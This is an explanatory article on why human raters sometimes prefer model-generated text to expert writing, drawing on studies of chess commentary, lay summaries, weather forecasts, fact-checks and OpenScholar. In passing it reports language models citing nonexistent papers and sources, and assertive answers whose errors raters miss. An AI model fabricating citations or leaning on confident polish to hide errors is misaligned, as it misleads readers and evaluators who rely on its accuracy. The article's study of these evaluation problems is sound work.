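# Why human raters sometimes prefer machine-generated text to expert writing, and what this means for evaluation

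## How generated text is compared with expert writing

Language models now produce legal memos, medical reports, translations and game commentary, which experienced people also write. To find out how good the generated text is, researchers often show people a generated text and a human-written text for the same task and ask them to judge the two. In some of these comparisons, people rate the generated text higher, sometimes even when they find more mistakes in it. What such a result means depends on who wrote the human text and for whom, who judged the texts, and what question the judges answered.

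### The four parties

The *expert writer* produces the human text under a *brief*, which sets the purpose, reader, length and time allowed. The expert writes for an *intended reader* and leaves out facts and definitions that this reader already knows. The *model* produces the competing text, usually from a prompt that researchers wrote for the test. The *rater*, whom many papers call an annotator, scores the texts or chooses between them. Some raters are crowd workers with no training in the subject. Others are professionals in the field, called *expert judges* here to distinguish them from the expert writer.

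The rater and the intended reader are often different people, and researchers do not always agree on who the intended reader is. Chess commentary is an example. Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, required their raters to be good at chess and called them "the true audiences" of such work. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, also recruited strong players, but remarked that the main audience is often beginners. A comment that assumes much chess knowledge may suit strong players but confuse beginners.

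### Scores, choices and dimensions

A rater can score each text, for example from 1 to 7, or compare two texts for the same task and pick the better one. Researchers use these comparisons to compute a *win rate*, the share of pairs in which raters preferred one source of text to the other.

Scoring two answers separately and choosing between them do not always produce the same winner. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and choices for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The scores and choices matched in only about 41% of pairs. Most mismatched pairs were tied under one procedure and had a winner under the other, but in about 14% of all pairs the two procedures produced opposite winners.

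Asking raters to choose between texts may work better than asking them to score each one when quality is hard to define. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work products for 30 tasks, with prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared the results in pairs and also scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. The paired choices matched the intended quality order better than the rubric scores did (0.669 against 0.542 on a win-rate measure) and took less than half the time. However, a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning texts were, or in what respect.

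Researchers also have to decide whether to ask raters for one overall judgment or for separate judgments of qualities such as correctness and fluency. Raters who give an overall judgment decide for themselves what matters, and they tend to give form a lot of weight. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked untrained raters to explain why they took a text for human or machine writing. Of the reasons they gave, 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. The raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gave overall scores and also marked ten types of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less, so an answer with false statements could still score well.

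Scoring dimensions separately makes such errors visible if raters can keep the dimensions apart, but often they cannot. Their overall impression of a text influences their score on each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters also gave lower marks for factual accuracy to answers that did not fit the prompt, although a poor fit does not make a statement false. Studies also use the names of dimensions inconsistently. According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), 165 papers on text generation used 204 named dimensions of quality, and "fluency" alone covered 15 different criteria. Comparing two studies on "clarity" or "completeness" therefore requires checking the instructions given to raters.

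### The reference as competitor and as yardstick

The human text in a comparison is called the *reference*, and researchers use it in two ways. They can give it to raters along with the generated text and have them score both. They can also use it in a *reference-based metric*, a formula that scores generated text by its similarity to the reference. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. These metrics use the reference as a *gold standard*, which means researchers treat it as correct, or as the best attainable, and count differences from it as error.

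In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that about 95% of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 used automatic scores. BLEU and its relative ROUGE were still among the most common. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an *LLM judge*, a language model in place of a human rater, and 43% used human raters, down from 51% earlier in the period.

A study can use the same human-written text both as the reference for an automatic metric and as a competitor to generated text in human ratings. Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected about 298,000 pairs of chess moves and comments from GameKnot, an online forum where players annotate their own games. They used these comments to compute BLEU scores for their models and also had raters judge them alongside the generated comments. If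 raters prefer the generated text, the reference was not the best attainable, and distance from it is a doubtful measure of error.

### Chess commentary in 2024

Kim and colleagues drew their references from the same forum collection. The task was to explain a single chess move in a sentence or two. Chess engines play far better than any person, but they output a number and a list of moves. Language models write readable explanations but often make mistakes about the position. Kim and colleagues combined the two by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they used between July and October 2024, an engine's evaluation of the move and the chess concepts the move affects most, such as king safety or passed pawns. To find these concepts, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the engine Leela Chess Zero. The classifiers score every concept before and after the move, and the concepts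 whose scores change most go into the prompt.

Five chess players rated the comments. All had Chess.com rapid ratings above 1500, with an average of 1776, so they count as expert judges. The forum members were amateurs who knew their own games well, so they count as expert writers only in a loose sense. For each of 50 moves, the raters saw five comments in random order: the forum reference and one each from the 2018 model of Jhamtani and colleagues, GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation, and the full system. Each rater scored 250 comments, which took about four hours. They rated correctness on a three-point scale and the other dimensions on five-point scales, and Kim and colleagues converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1.

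| | Forum reference | GPT-4o, unaided | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Words per comment | 15.6 | 27.1 | 28.5 |

The full system scored about the same as the references, which were forum comments, on correctness and clearly higher on everything else. Raters found unaided GPT-4o's comments much less correct than the references, and often noticed that they mentioned illegal moves or pieces that were not on the board. They still gave them higher marks for completeness, clarity and fluency. Kim and colleagues tested each method for significance only against their full system, so unaided GPT-4o's lead over the references in completeness (0.40 to 0.30) is less certain than the full system's (0.59 to 0.30). Raters may well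 have liked the generated comments better overall, but that is an inference from the separate scores, because they were not asked for an overall preference.

The raters agreed with one another on correctness and on little else. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate that chance alone would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for correctness, 0.24 for both relevance and completeness, 0.23 for fluency and 0.18 for clarity.

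Low agreement between raters is common in this kind of work, even among professionals. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge translations one at a time and side by side. Their agreement on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.22 to 0.36 and was somewhat higher when they compared translations side by side. But Song and colleagues deliberately paired translations of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart. The chess comments differed a great deal in length and style, and five strong players still ranked them differently. With so few raters, a different five might have given a noticeably different average for clarity. Correctness, on which the references did well, is the most reliable of the five scores.

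### Three explanations

The chess scores fit three explanations, and more than one of them may be true:

- Generated text serves the rater better, because it explains more of what the rater wants to know.
- The ease and polish of generated text mislead the rater, who takes smooth, detailed prose for good content.
- The comparison is unfair to the expert, because the reference was a poor sample of expert writing or followed a different brief.

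The completeness scores are the best evidence that raters noticed better chess content when it was there. The full system's comments were nearly twice as long as the references and scored nearly twice as high. Length alone cannot explain the higher scores, because all three versions of GPT-4o wrote comments of about the same length. Unaided, the model averaged 27.1 words and scored 0.40 for completeness. With the engine's evaluation it averaged 26.2 words and scored 0.49, and with the concepts added, it averaged 28.5 words and scored 0.59.

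That argument does not apply to unaided GPT-4o, which had no such help and made many more mistakes. The second explanation is more convincing here. For one sample queen move, the forum player wrote, "Exchanging rook will give more oportunities to attack the king". The comment from unaided GPT-4o was more than twice as long. It listed avoiding exchanges as a merit of the move, which Kim and colleagues mark as an error, and mentioned "several critical squares" without naming any. A hurried rater could mistake this for the fuller analysis, and the instructions allowed raters about a minute a page and discouraged long study of the board.

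Even so, the raters noticed many of the errors, since unaided GPT-4o scored only 0.36 for correctness. If polish misled them, it did so mainly on the other dimensions. The instruction sheet may also explain part of the effect. It defined clarity as "clear and detailed", and its example of a clear sentence was the unclear one with two more moves added. Its example of a complete comment was also the longer of two. Raters who followed these instructions would have favoured longer comments even if polish had not misled them.

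On the third explanation, Kim and colleagues note that the references often contain grammatical mistakes and informal language. Their results also suggest that the references were easy to match, since the 2018 model, whose comments averaged only 8.9 words, scored slightly above them on both clarity (0.66) and fluency (0.64). Jhamtani and colleagues had found problems with the human comments when they collected them. Their raters accepted only about 70% as correct for the move on the board. The comments often discussed more of the game than that one move, and some were very ungrammatical or too concise. The researchers had also split comments of several sentences into separate items, so a sentence could lose its context. A player who annotates a whole game for fellow forum members has a different task from a model that only has to explain one move.

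Human text can still win when the references are poor. In 2019, Zang and colleagues had raters score human comments from the same forum alongside generated ones. The human comments had the best overall score, 3.84 out of 5, against 3.61 for the best model. The two studies are not strictly comparable because they used different moves and raters, but the human comments came from the same source, and the 2019 models were much weaker than GPT-4o at writing. The 2024 result is also dated, since GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer tests of chess commentary, such as *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), compare 2026 models with references from grandmaster-level annotations.

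## The view that generated text serves the reader better

According to this view, raters who prefer generated text are right about what they need. The generated text is more useful to them because it includes facts that they don't know and the expert leaves out. The expert may still know more and make fewer mistakes, but a rater who wanted to understand something is right to prefer the only text that explained it.

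### Why experts leave things out

Writers adapt a text to the people they expect to read it, which linguists call *audience design*. They rely on *common ground*, the knowledge that writer and reader share and know that they share. A cardiologist who writes to another cardiologist doesn't define "ejection fraction", because the colleague already knows what it means. The text's *omitted background* is everything the writer leaves out for this reason.

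Some biomedical journals publish both an abstract for specialists and a lay summary for the public, and comparing the two shows what experts add for lay readers. In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) collected 62,886 such pairs from 12 journals. The researchers themselves or other experts had written the lay summaries. Two annotators checked 250 passages from a subset that Guo and colleagues had selected for new content, and found information missing from the abstract in 62.8% of them. Most of these additions gave motivation, such as how common a disease is or when it broke out (76.4%). Others were definitions (38.2%) or examples (10.8%), and some passages contained more than one kind.

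Experts also omit background by mistake, because they misjudge what outsiders know. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber studied this *curse of knowledge* in 1989. They told participants what several companies had earned and asked them to predict the forecasts of people who had not seen the figures. The predictions leaned towards the true earnings, although the participants would have made more money by ignoring what they knew. Experts who write for the public have a similar problem, because they find it hard to imagine not knowing a familiar fact. The lay summaries may be an example. They were easier to read than the abstracts but still at college level on the Coleman-Liau formula, which estimates the schooling a reader needs from word and sentence length. This is weak evidence, because the formula cannot detect a missing explanation.

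A writer may leave out a definition because the text is for colleagues who already know it, or because the writer has misjudged what the public knows. The difference matters because the first text is well written for its intended readers and the second fails them. A rater who doesn't know the subject will mark both down in the same way.

A language model has little information about its reader beyond the prompt, and people rarely mention in a prompt what they already know, so explaining terms and context is a safe default. Developers also train chat models on people's ratings of answers, which reinforces the habit if raters like explanations. A reader from outside the field who compares the model's answer with an expert's then finds the background they need only in the model's.

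### An example: Zika virus in breast milk

One abstract in the collection of Guo and colleagues mentions reports of Zika virus RNA in breast milk and adds that "evidence conflicts as to whether this RNA represents infectious virus". A virologist needs nothing more. Other readers also need to know the following:

- Mosquitoes spread Zika, and infection during pregnancy can cause birth defects.
- RNA is the virus's genetic material.
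- Laboratory tests can detect RNA from virus that is no longer intact, and only intact virus can infect anyone.
- The practical question is whether a mother can infect her baby by breastfeeding.

A version for these readers might be:

> Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, which can cause birth defects when a pregnant woman catches it. Doctors have found RNA, the virus's genetic material, in the breast milk of infected mothers. That doesn't show that the milk can infect a baby, because tests also detect RNA from virus that is no longer intact. Studies disagree about whether the milk contains intact virus.

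This version takes 62 words to report the same finding as the original 25-word sentence. An outsider would probably call it clearer and more complete, and would be right, but a virologist would learn nothing from the extra words. The researchers knew that outsiders needed help here, and explained in their lay summary that finding RNA is not the same as finding intact virus.

### Lay summaries with generated background

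Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could write such explanations. They trained versions of BART, an older language model, that received the abstract along with related definitions or passages from Wikipedia or a medical dictionary. In a later version, they added GPT-4 and Llama 2. Twelve people with university degrees but no biomedical training rated passages from the experts' lay summaries and from four of the systems, without knowing which passages people had written. They scored each passage from 1 to 4 on grammar, understandability, factual correctness, how well it kept the meaning of the abstract, and whether the added information was relevant.

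The raters generally scored the generated explanations above the experts'. A mismatch between rater and intended reader does not easily explain this, because the raters were close to the audience the experts had in mind, educated people outside the field. The result fits the idea that experts misjudge the public. A lack of space could also be responsible, because the journals' lay summaries are on average shorter than the abstracts, and a writer who adds background has to cut something else.

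However, the experiment was very small. Raters saw passages for only four abstracts, and their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40). Guo and colleagues say that more abstracts and raters are needed to confirm the appeal of the generated summaries.

Some of the added background was also false. In Guo and colleagues' published examples, one BART system stated that mosquitoes transmit Marburg virus, and another that Marburg virus causes Ebola. GPT-4, working with definitions from Wikipedia, wrote that Zika affects a gene in a fruit fly, apparently because the search had returned the wrong entry. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that readers without medical training cannot be expected to notice the first two errors. Such readers can judge whether an explanation made a passage easier to follow, but not whether it was true.

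### Weather forecasts for oil rigs

A computer can also serve readers better without adding any background, by choosing words that everyone understands the same way. The best evidence comes from SumTime, a rule-based program from the early 2000s that turned numerical weather predictions into short forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Its developers first studied how human forecasters wrote. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005), Reiter, Sripada and colleagues reported that the forecasters preferred different near-synonyms and sometimes meant different things by the same word. Reiter and Sripada had already argued in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (2002) that such variation is normal, and that speakers of the same language probably attach slightly different meanings to many words.

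Ehud Reiter, who led the project, later described the problem in *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, an article for Arria, the software company where he was chief scientist. Some people took "by evening" to mean 18:00, others 21:00 and others midnight. If a forecaster writes that strong winds will arrive "by evening" and means 18:00, a rig crew that takes it to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00. Almost everyone agreed on what "by midnight" meant, so the team recommended phrases like it.

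In one set of forecast data, the wind became light and variable at midnight. All three professional forecasters who described it wrote "by late evening", while SumTime wrote "by midnight". In an example of the curse of knowledge, each forecaster presumably knew what he or she meant by "late evening" and had no reason to suspect that readers might understand it differently.

*NLG Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides by Reiter, describes a test of the program in which just over 70 regular readers of marine forecasts compared texts for five sets of weather data. Each set had a forecaster's text, a SumTime text and a hybrid, which gave the forecaster's information in SumTime's wording. Readers saw two of the three versions and chose the more appropriate, the more accurate and the easier to read. They found SumTime's text more appropriate than the forecaster's in 43% of cases and less appropriate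 in 27%, and saw no difference in the rest. For ease of reading, 51% preferred the hybrid and 17% preferred the forecaster's text.

The hybrid result is especially useful because the two texts gave the same information and differed only in wording. The readers used such forecasts regularly, so they were the intended audience and did not need extra background. Polish is unlikely to have misled them, since a marine forecast is a string of abbreviations and numbers. Readers also thought SumTime's texts were more accurate (51% against 33%), but Reiter does not count this result as significant because the team had not planned that test in advance.

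Computer-generated text does not always serve readers better. LMU's *AI-generated news is harder to understand* (2024) describes a survey in which more than 3,000 people in the UK each rated one of 24 news articles. Journalists wrote half of the articles by hand and produced the other half with the help of automation. Readers found the handwritten articles easier to understand and criticised the automated ones for their choice of words and use of numbers. SumTime, by contrast, did well on wording because its developers had studied how people understood particular phrases.

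### Fact-checks of COVID-19 claims

Readers may also prefer generated text because it leaves out things they don't want. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues collected professional fact-checks of false claims from the first months of the pandemic and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and the small model Mistral 7B write articles about the same claims. They prompted the models to consider the credibility of the sources, the evidence and possible alternative explanations.

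The professional articles averaged 765 words and the generated ones only 335, although the prompt had asked for about 800. For the reader test, Zhou and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the professional article had between 250 and 400 words. This left 167 pairs of nearly equal average length (351 and 334 words). Ninety-nine adults in the United States each compared five pairs, without knowing that models had written any of the articles. Readers favoured the generated article for clarity in about 62% of responses, and in about the same share for necessary information and for persuasiveness. They favoured the professional article for necessary information in about 30% of responses and had no preference in the rest.

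Participants said they liked generated articles that started with the main point, kept to the subject and used everyday words. They described some of the professional articles as scattered or full of unnecessary detail, and complained that some gave too much attention to the false claim. They also preferred the calm tone of the generated articles and found some of the professional ones angry or accusatory. Only a few of their reasons concerned background. Readers mostly wanted a direct answer about the claim, whereas professional fact-checks often also cover where the claim came from and who spread it.

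Some of these reasons support the view that the generated text was more useful, since a reader can judge whether an article gets to the point. Other reasons are less reliable. Participants said the generated articles seemed professional and cited reputable sources, but Zhou and colleagues note that these citations were sometimes wrong or referred to sources that did not exist. The study did not check the articles' accuracy, so its results concern their appeal and not their value as fact-checks.

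Most readers found the generated articles clearer than the professional ones, even though two readability formulas rated them as requiring more years of schooling to understand. The readers may well have been right, since these formulas ignore how a writer organises an article. But word and sentence length still seemed to matter, because readers were more likely to prefer a generated article for clarity when it had a lower score on one of the formulas, Flesch-Kincaid.

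### OpenScholar and expert answers to research questions

The raters in the lay summary and COVID-19 studies were not specialists. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is a stronger test because its judges were researchers in the relevant fields. The paper describes a system that answers scientific questions from a database of 45 million open-access papers. It searches for relevant passages, ranks them and gives the best ones to a language model, which drafts an answer with citations. The model then writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises it. Finally, it checks that statements which need a citation have one. Asai and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o and with their own much smaller model, OpenScholar-8B, and also tested GPT-4o alone, without search.

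Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered 108 questions about recent work in computer science, physics and biomedicine. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could search for papers but not use language models, and each answer took 56 minutes on average. Sixteen expert judges then compared these answers with the generated ones. Twelve of the judges had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. One to three judges assessed each pair, each spending about five minutes on it, and their agreement was 0.68.

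| | GPT-4o alone | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred generated answer | 32% | 51% | 70% |
| Tie | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| Judges preferred expert's answer | 54% | 37% | 23% |
| Organisation (1 to 5) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.47 (+0.8) |
| Coverage (1 to 5) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.38 (+0.9) |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 4.30 (0.0) |

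The numbers in brackets are each system's margin above or below the experts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed the system with the University of Washington, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced. The published abstract, reproduced by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, gives the same three win rates.

Judges preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer to the expert's in 51% of comparisons and the expert's in only 37%, with the rest tied. The separate scores help to explain why. OpenScholar-8B's answers were less well organised and less relevant than the experts', but they covered more. GPT-4o on its own wrote better organised answers than the experts but covered slightly less, and it lost most comparisons. If good organisation had misled the judges, GPT-4o should have done better and OpenScholar-8B worse, so the judges seem to have cared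 more about content. However, most of the papers that GPT-4o cited did not exist, which may also have counted against it.

The judges' written reasons also support this view, though less clearly. Asai and colleagues examined 59 of them and found that coverage was a key factor in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citation quality in 9%. Judges sometimes criticised the system for citing outdated or less important papers.

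In this study, coverage meant the range of papers and topics and the amount of detail. This is different from background explanation, and researchers in a field need few definitions. But the expert answers might have been thin for a similar reason. The experts were answering their own questions, so they already knew which details mattered to them, and a judge who had not asked the question might want more. The experts also had to find and read papers by hand, while the system could search millions.

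### Do longer answers simply win?

Length might explain the result. Answers from OpenScholar-8B were 2.0 times as long as the experts', and those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long. If judges treat length as a sign of effort or knowledge, a longer answer could win without being more useful.

Asai and colleagues tested this on 50 randomly chosen questions. They had GPT-4o shorten the larger system's answers to under 300 words, though the results averaged 333, close to the length of the experts' answers. Judges preferred the shortened answers to the experts' or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers, so cutting more than half the words made almost no difference. But the judges also often commented that both the shortened and the expert answers needed more detail, which suggests that they found the extra length of the original answers useful.

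Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives answer lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the experts, which differ from the published paper's figures. By that count, the shortened answers had fewer words than a typical expert answer, which makes their success more impressive.

The test rules out length as the main cause for one system, but Asai and colleagues did not shorten the answers of OpenScholar-8B, which had a smaller lead over the experts. They also reported wins and ties together, so the shortened answers may have won less often and tied more often than the full ones. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to shorten them, and this may have made them easier to read, which could also influence judges.

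Judges gave the shortened answers a higher average score for coverage (4.6) than the full answers (4.38), even though a summary cannot contain more than the text it summarises. The gap may exist because the two averages come from different sets of questions. If not, judges were scoring how well an answer seemed to cover the subject for its length, rather than how much it contained.

### Background that the question did not require

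Raters may also reward background that an answer doesn't need. Asai and colleagues found signs of this in a separate set of 100 computer science questions. Experts with doctorates listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a language model scored answers against these lists. The experts often asked for background, elaboration or a discussion of challenges, even when the question could be answered without them. Asai and colleagues say that language models are good at supplying background, which can give them an advantage over systems that simply answer the question.

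This shows that specialists may ask for background when they describe a good answer, although they would probably leave much of it out when writing to a colleague. The judges of the 108 answers may not have made the same demand, since they compared whole texts and did not use the lists. The experts who made the lists may also have picked up this preference for background from models. After a first search, they saw answers from four AI systems and could revise their lists before Asai and colleagues used them for scoring.

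## The view that easy, polished writing misleads raters

Raters may also prefer generated text by mistake. They can tell at once whether a text reads smoothly, but checking whether it is correct takes knowledge, time and sources that many of them lack. On this view, they judge by how easy the text is to read, how long it is, how confident it sounds and how tidy it looks. Language models do well on all of these whether or not they have the facts right, so raters may choose the generated text even when the expert's is better.

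The conditions in which crowd workers rate texts make this plausible. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo paid raters £0.60 to check two answers for errors, and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so raters typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. They agreed closely on whether an answer refused the request (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement), but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64), which takes far more work to establish.

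### Processing fluency

Psychologists call the feeling that a text is easy to read *processing fluency*. People use this feeling as information about whatever they are judging. In a review of hundreds of experiments, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) describe how it influences judgments of popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in colours that stood out well against the white screen, such as blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the hard-to-read statements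 true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, makes the more general point that people accept easy statements more readily even when the ease has an incidental cause.

The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an average effect of about 0.49. Raters comparing two whole texts meet many more differences in ease, but they also have much more content to judge, so these figures don't predict how often ease would decide the comparison.

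People also don't always treat ease as a good sign. In *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease* (2006), participants normally relied more on thoughts that came to mind easily, but the effect reversed when the experimenters described ease as bad. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that the effect of ease depends on what people want to believe, and that ease lowers their evaluation when it supports an unwelcome conclusion. A rater who distrusts smooth prose might therefore mark it down.

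### The halo effect

Being easy to read can also raise a text's scores for other qualities through the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977) reports the classic experiment, which used two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their overall impression of him changed their ratings even of qualities they could see and hear for themselves.

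The students didn't notice this influence. Those who saw the cold interview said that disliking the instructor had not affected their ratings of his accent and appearance, and believed instead that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. This is a reason to be cautious about raters' explanations of their choices. When OpenScholar's judges wrote that they preferred an answer for its coverage, coverage may have been the reason, or they may have liked the answer first and then credited it with good coverage.

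Human raters may give a smooth text a higher score for accuracy because it makes a good overall impression. LLM judges can have a similar problem. The experiments in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) included telling a judge to score one quality and ignore all others, and adding a second step to check whether other qualities had affected the score.

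### A model of the rater's choice

A small model with invented numbers shows how a rater can prefer the weaker text. Suppose each text has a *checkable quality*, which a rater with enough time and knowledge could verify, and an ease of reading, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The expert's text has quality 8 and ease 4, and the generated text has quality 6 and ease 8. The rater gives quality a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives ease the rest:

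score = w × quality + (1 − w) × ease

The expert's text then scores 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w, and the generated text scores 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w. The expert's text scores higher only if w is greater than 2/3.

| Weight on quality (w) | Expert's text | Generated text | Rater prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | Generated |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | Generated |
| 2/3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | Expert's |

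A rater who cares equally about quality and ease therefore picks the generated text. If raters' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of them would pick it, giving the model a 67% win rate even though every rater could see that the expert's text was more accurate.

The threshold depends on how far apart the texts are:

threshold = gap in ease / (gap in ease + gap in quality)

Here the threshold is 4 / (4 + 2), or 2/3. If an editor raised the ease of the expert's text from 4 to 7 without changing its content, the gap in ease would shrink to 1 and the threshold would fall to 1/3. Most raters would then prefer the expert's text.

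Raters who know the subject probably give more weight to content, because they can spot an error without looking anything up. In the experiments on financial analysis in *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), amateurs gave higher scores to GPT-4's texts, while experts gave higher scores to those of professional analysts. More time, access to sources, and instructions that direct attention to content should have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters had to mark errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely.

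But raters who pay more attention to errors don't necessarily prefer the human text. The references in that experiment included professional news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They came third of five sources with raters who gave only an overall score (3.62 out of 5), and last, by a tiny margin, with raters who first looked for errors (3.50). Those raters reported factual errors in 8.3% of the references, a higher rate than for any of the four models.

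The model so far assumes that raters see quality accurately and simply care about ease as well. The halo effect makes their position worse, because ease then changes how they see quality. Suppose a share *h* of the quality that a rater perceives really comes from ease:

perceived quality = (1 − h) × quality + h × ease

With h = 0.4, the expert's text seems to have a quality of 6.4 and the generated text 6.8, so even a rater who tries to judge by quality alone prefers the generated text. With these numbers, that happens whenever h is greater than 1/3.

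### Assertive answers hide errors

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether style affects how many errors people notice. They tried to vary only the style of the text by telling five language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of raters gave overall scores and another marked errors, and neither group saw the instructions given to the models. The researchers also carefully checked a subset of answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

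| Share of answers with factual errors | Cautious | No style instruction | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to crowd raters | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| According to Hosking and colleagues | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Raters missed many errors in every style, but the gap between the error rates they and the researchers reported grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of information in the prompt, which raters found in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers found in 19.3%.

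The instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Many were refusals, which the table leaves out. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But the crowd raters' error counts fell as the researchers' counts rose, which should not have happened if the crowd raters had judged only the content.

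The same experiment is evidence against the idea that raters simply prefer whatever is easiest to read. In it, models also wrote either in short, simple words, as if to a child, or in long words and technical terms. Raters gave the complex answers slightly higher overall scores, although these should have been harder to process. Overall scores correlated with how complex raters thought an answer was (0.53) and more strongly with how assertive they thought it was (0.68). Raters apparently also reward signs of expertise, which can make a text harder to read. The correlations don't show which judgment influenced the other, because raters may also find an answer more assertive when they already think it is good.

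Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. But length doesn't always decide the result, since OpenScholar kept its lead over experts even with shortened answers.

### Paraphrased research papers

A model can also rewrite an expert's text, which keeps much more of the content the same. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took 3,000 passages, mostly from the introductions of papers on language technology published in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They asked colleagues and students for the prompts they used to improve their own writing, and chose ten, such as "Please polish the following text". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, then rewrote each passage using one of these prompts.

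For the reader test, Miletić and Falk ranked the pairs by how much the two versions differed in style and meaning, and picked 200 good ones from the top 300. Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs, so every pair had two readers. They judged which passage better fitted each of eight statements, two for each of four qualities, and how strongly. The clarity statements included "I read this text smoothly and fluently", and one excitement statement was "I am excited to read this paper in more depth".

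| | Average preference for the paraphrase (−2 to 2) | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The readers were specialists close to the papers' intended audience, so they needed no extra background. They still found the paraphrases clearer, even though these tended to use longer, more complex words than the originals. They also found the paraphrases more exciting, which fits the view that polished writing misleads raters. A reader who wants to read more of a paper because a model has reworded its introduction is responding to the wording, which reveals little about the research.

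The trust scores support this view less. If polish made readers believe a text, they should also have found the paraphrases more trustworthy, but the difference was tiny and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Readers disagreed most about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly favouring the paraphrases. Readers also had no clear preference in many pairs and preferred the original in a substantial share.

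Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the readers afterwards. They found the task hard and, except when judging clarity, very subjective. Most had used clues such as punctuation, bullet lists and repetitive wording to guess which passages a model had rewritten, but they were unsure of their guesses. They generally disliked the way language models write, whereas the study's overall ratings favoured the paraphrases.

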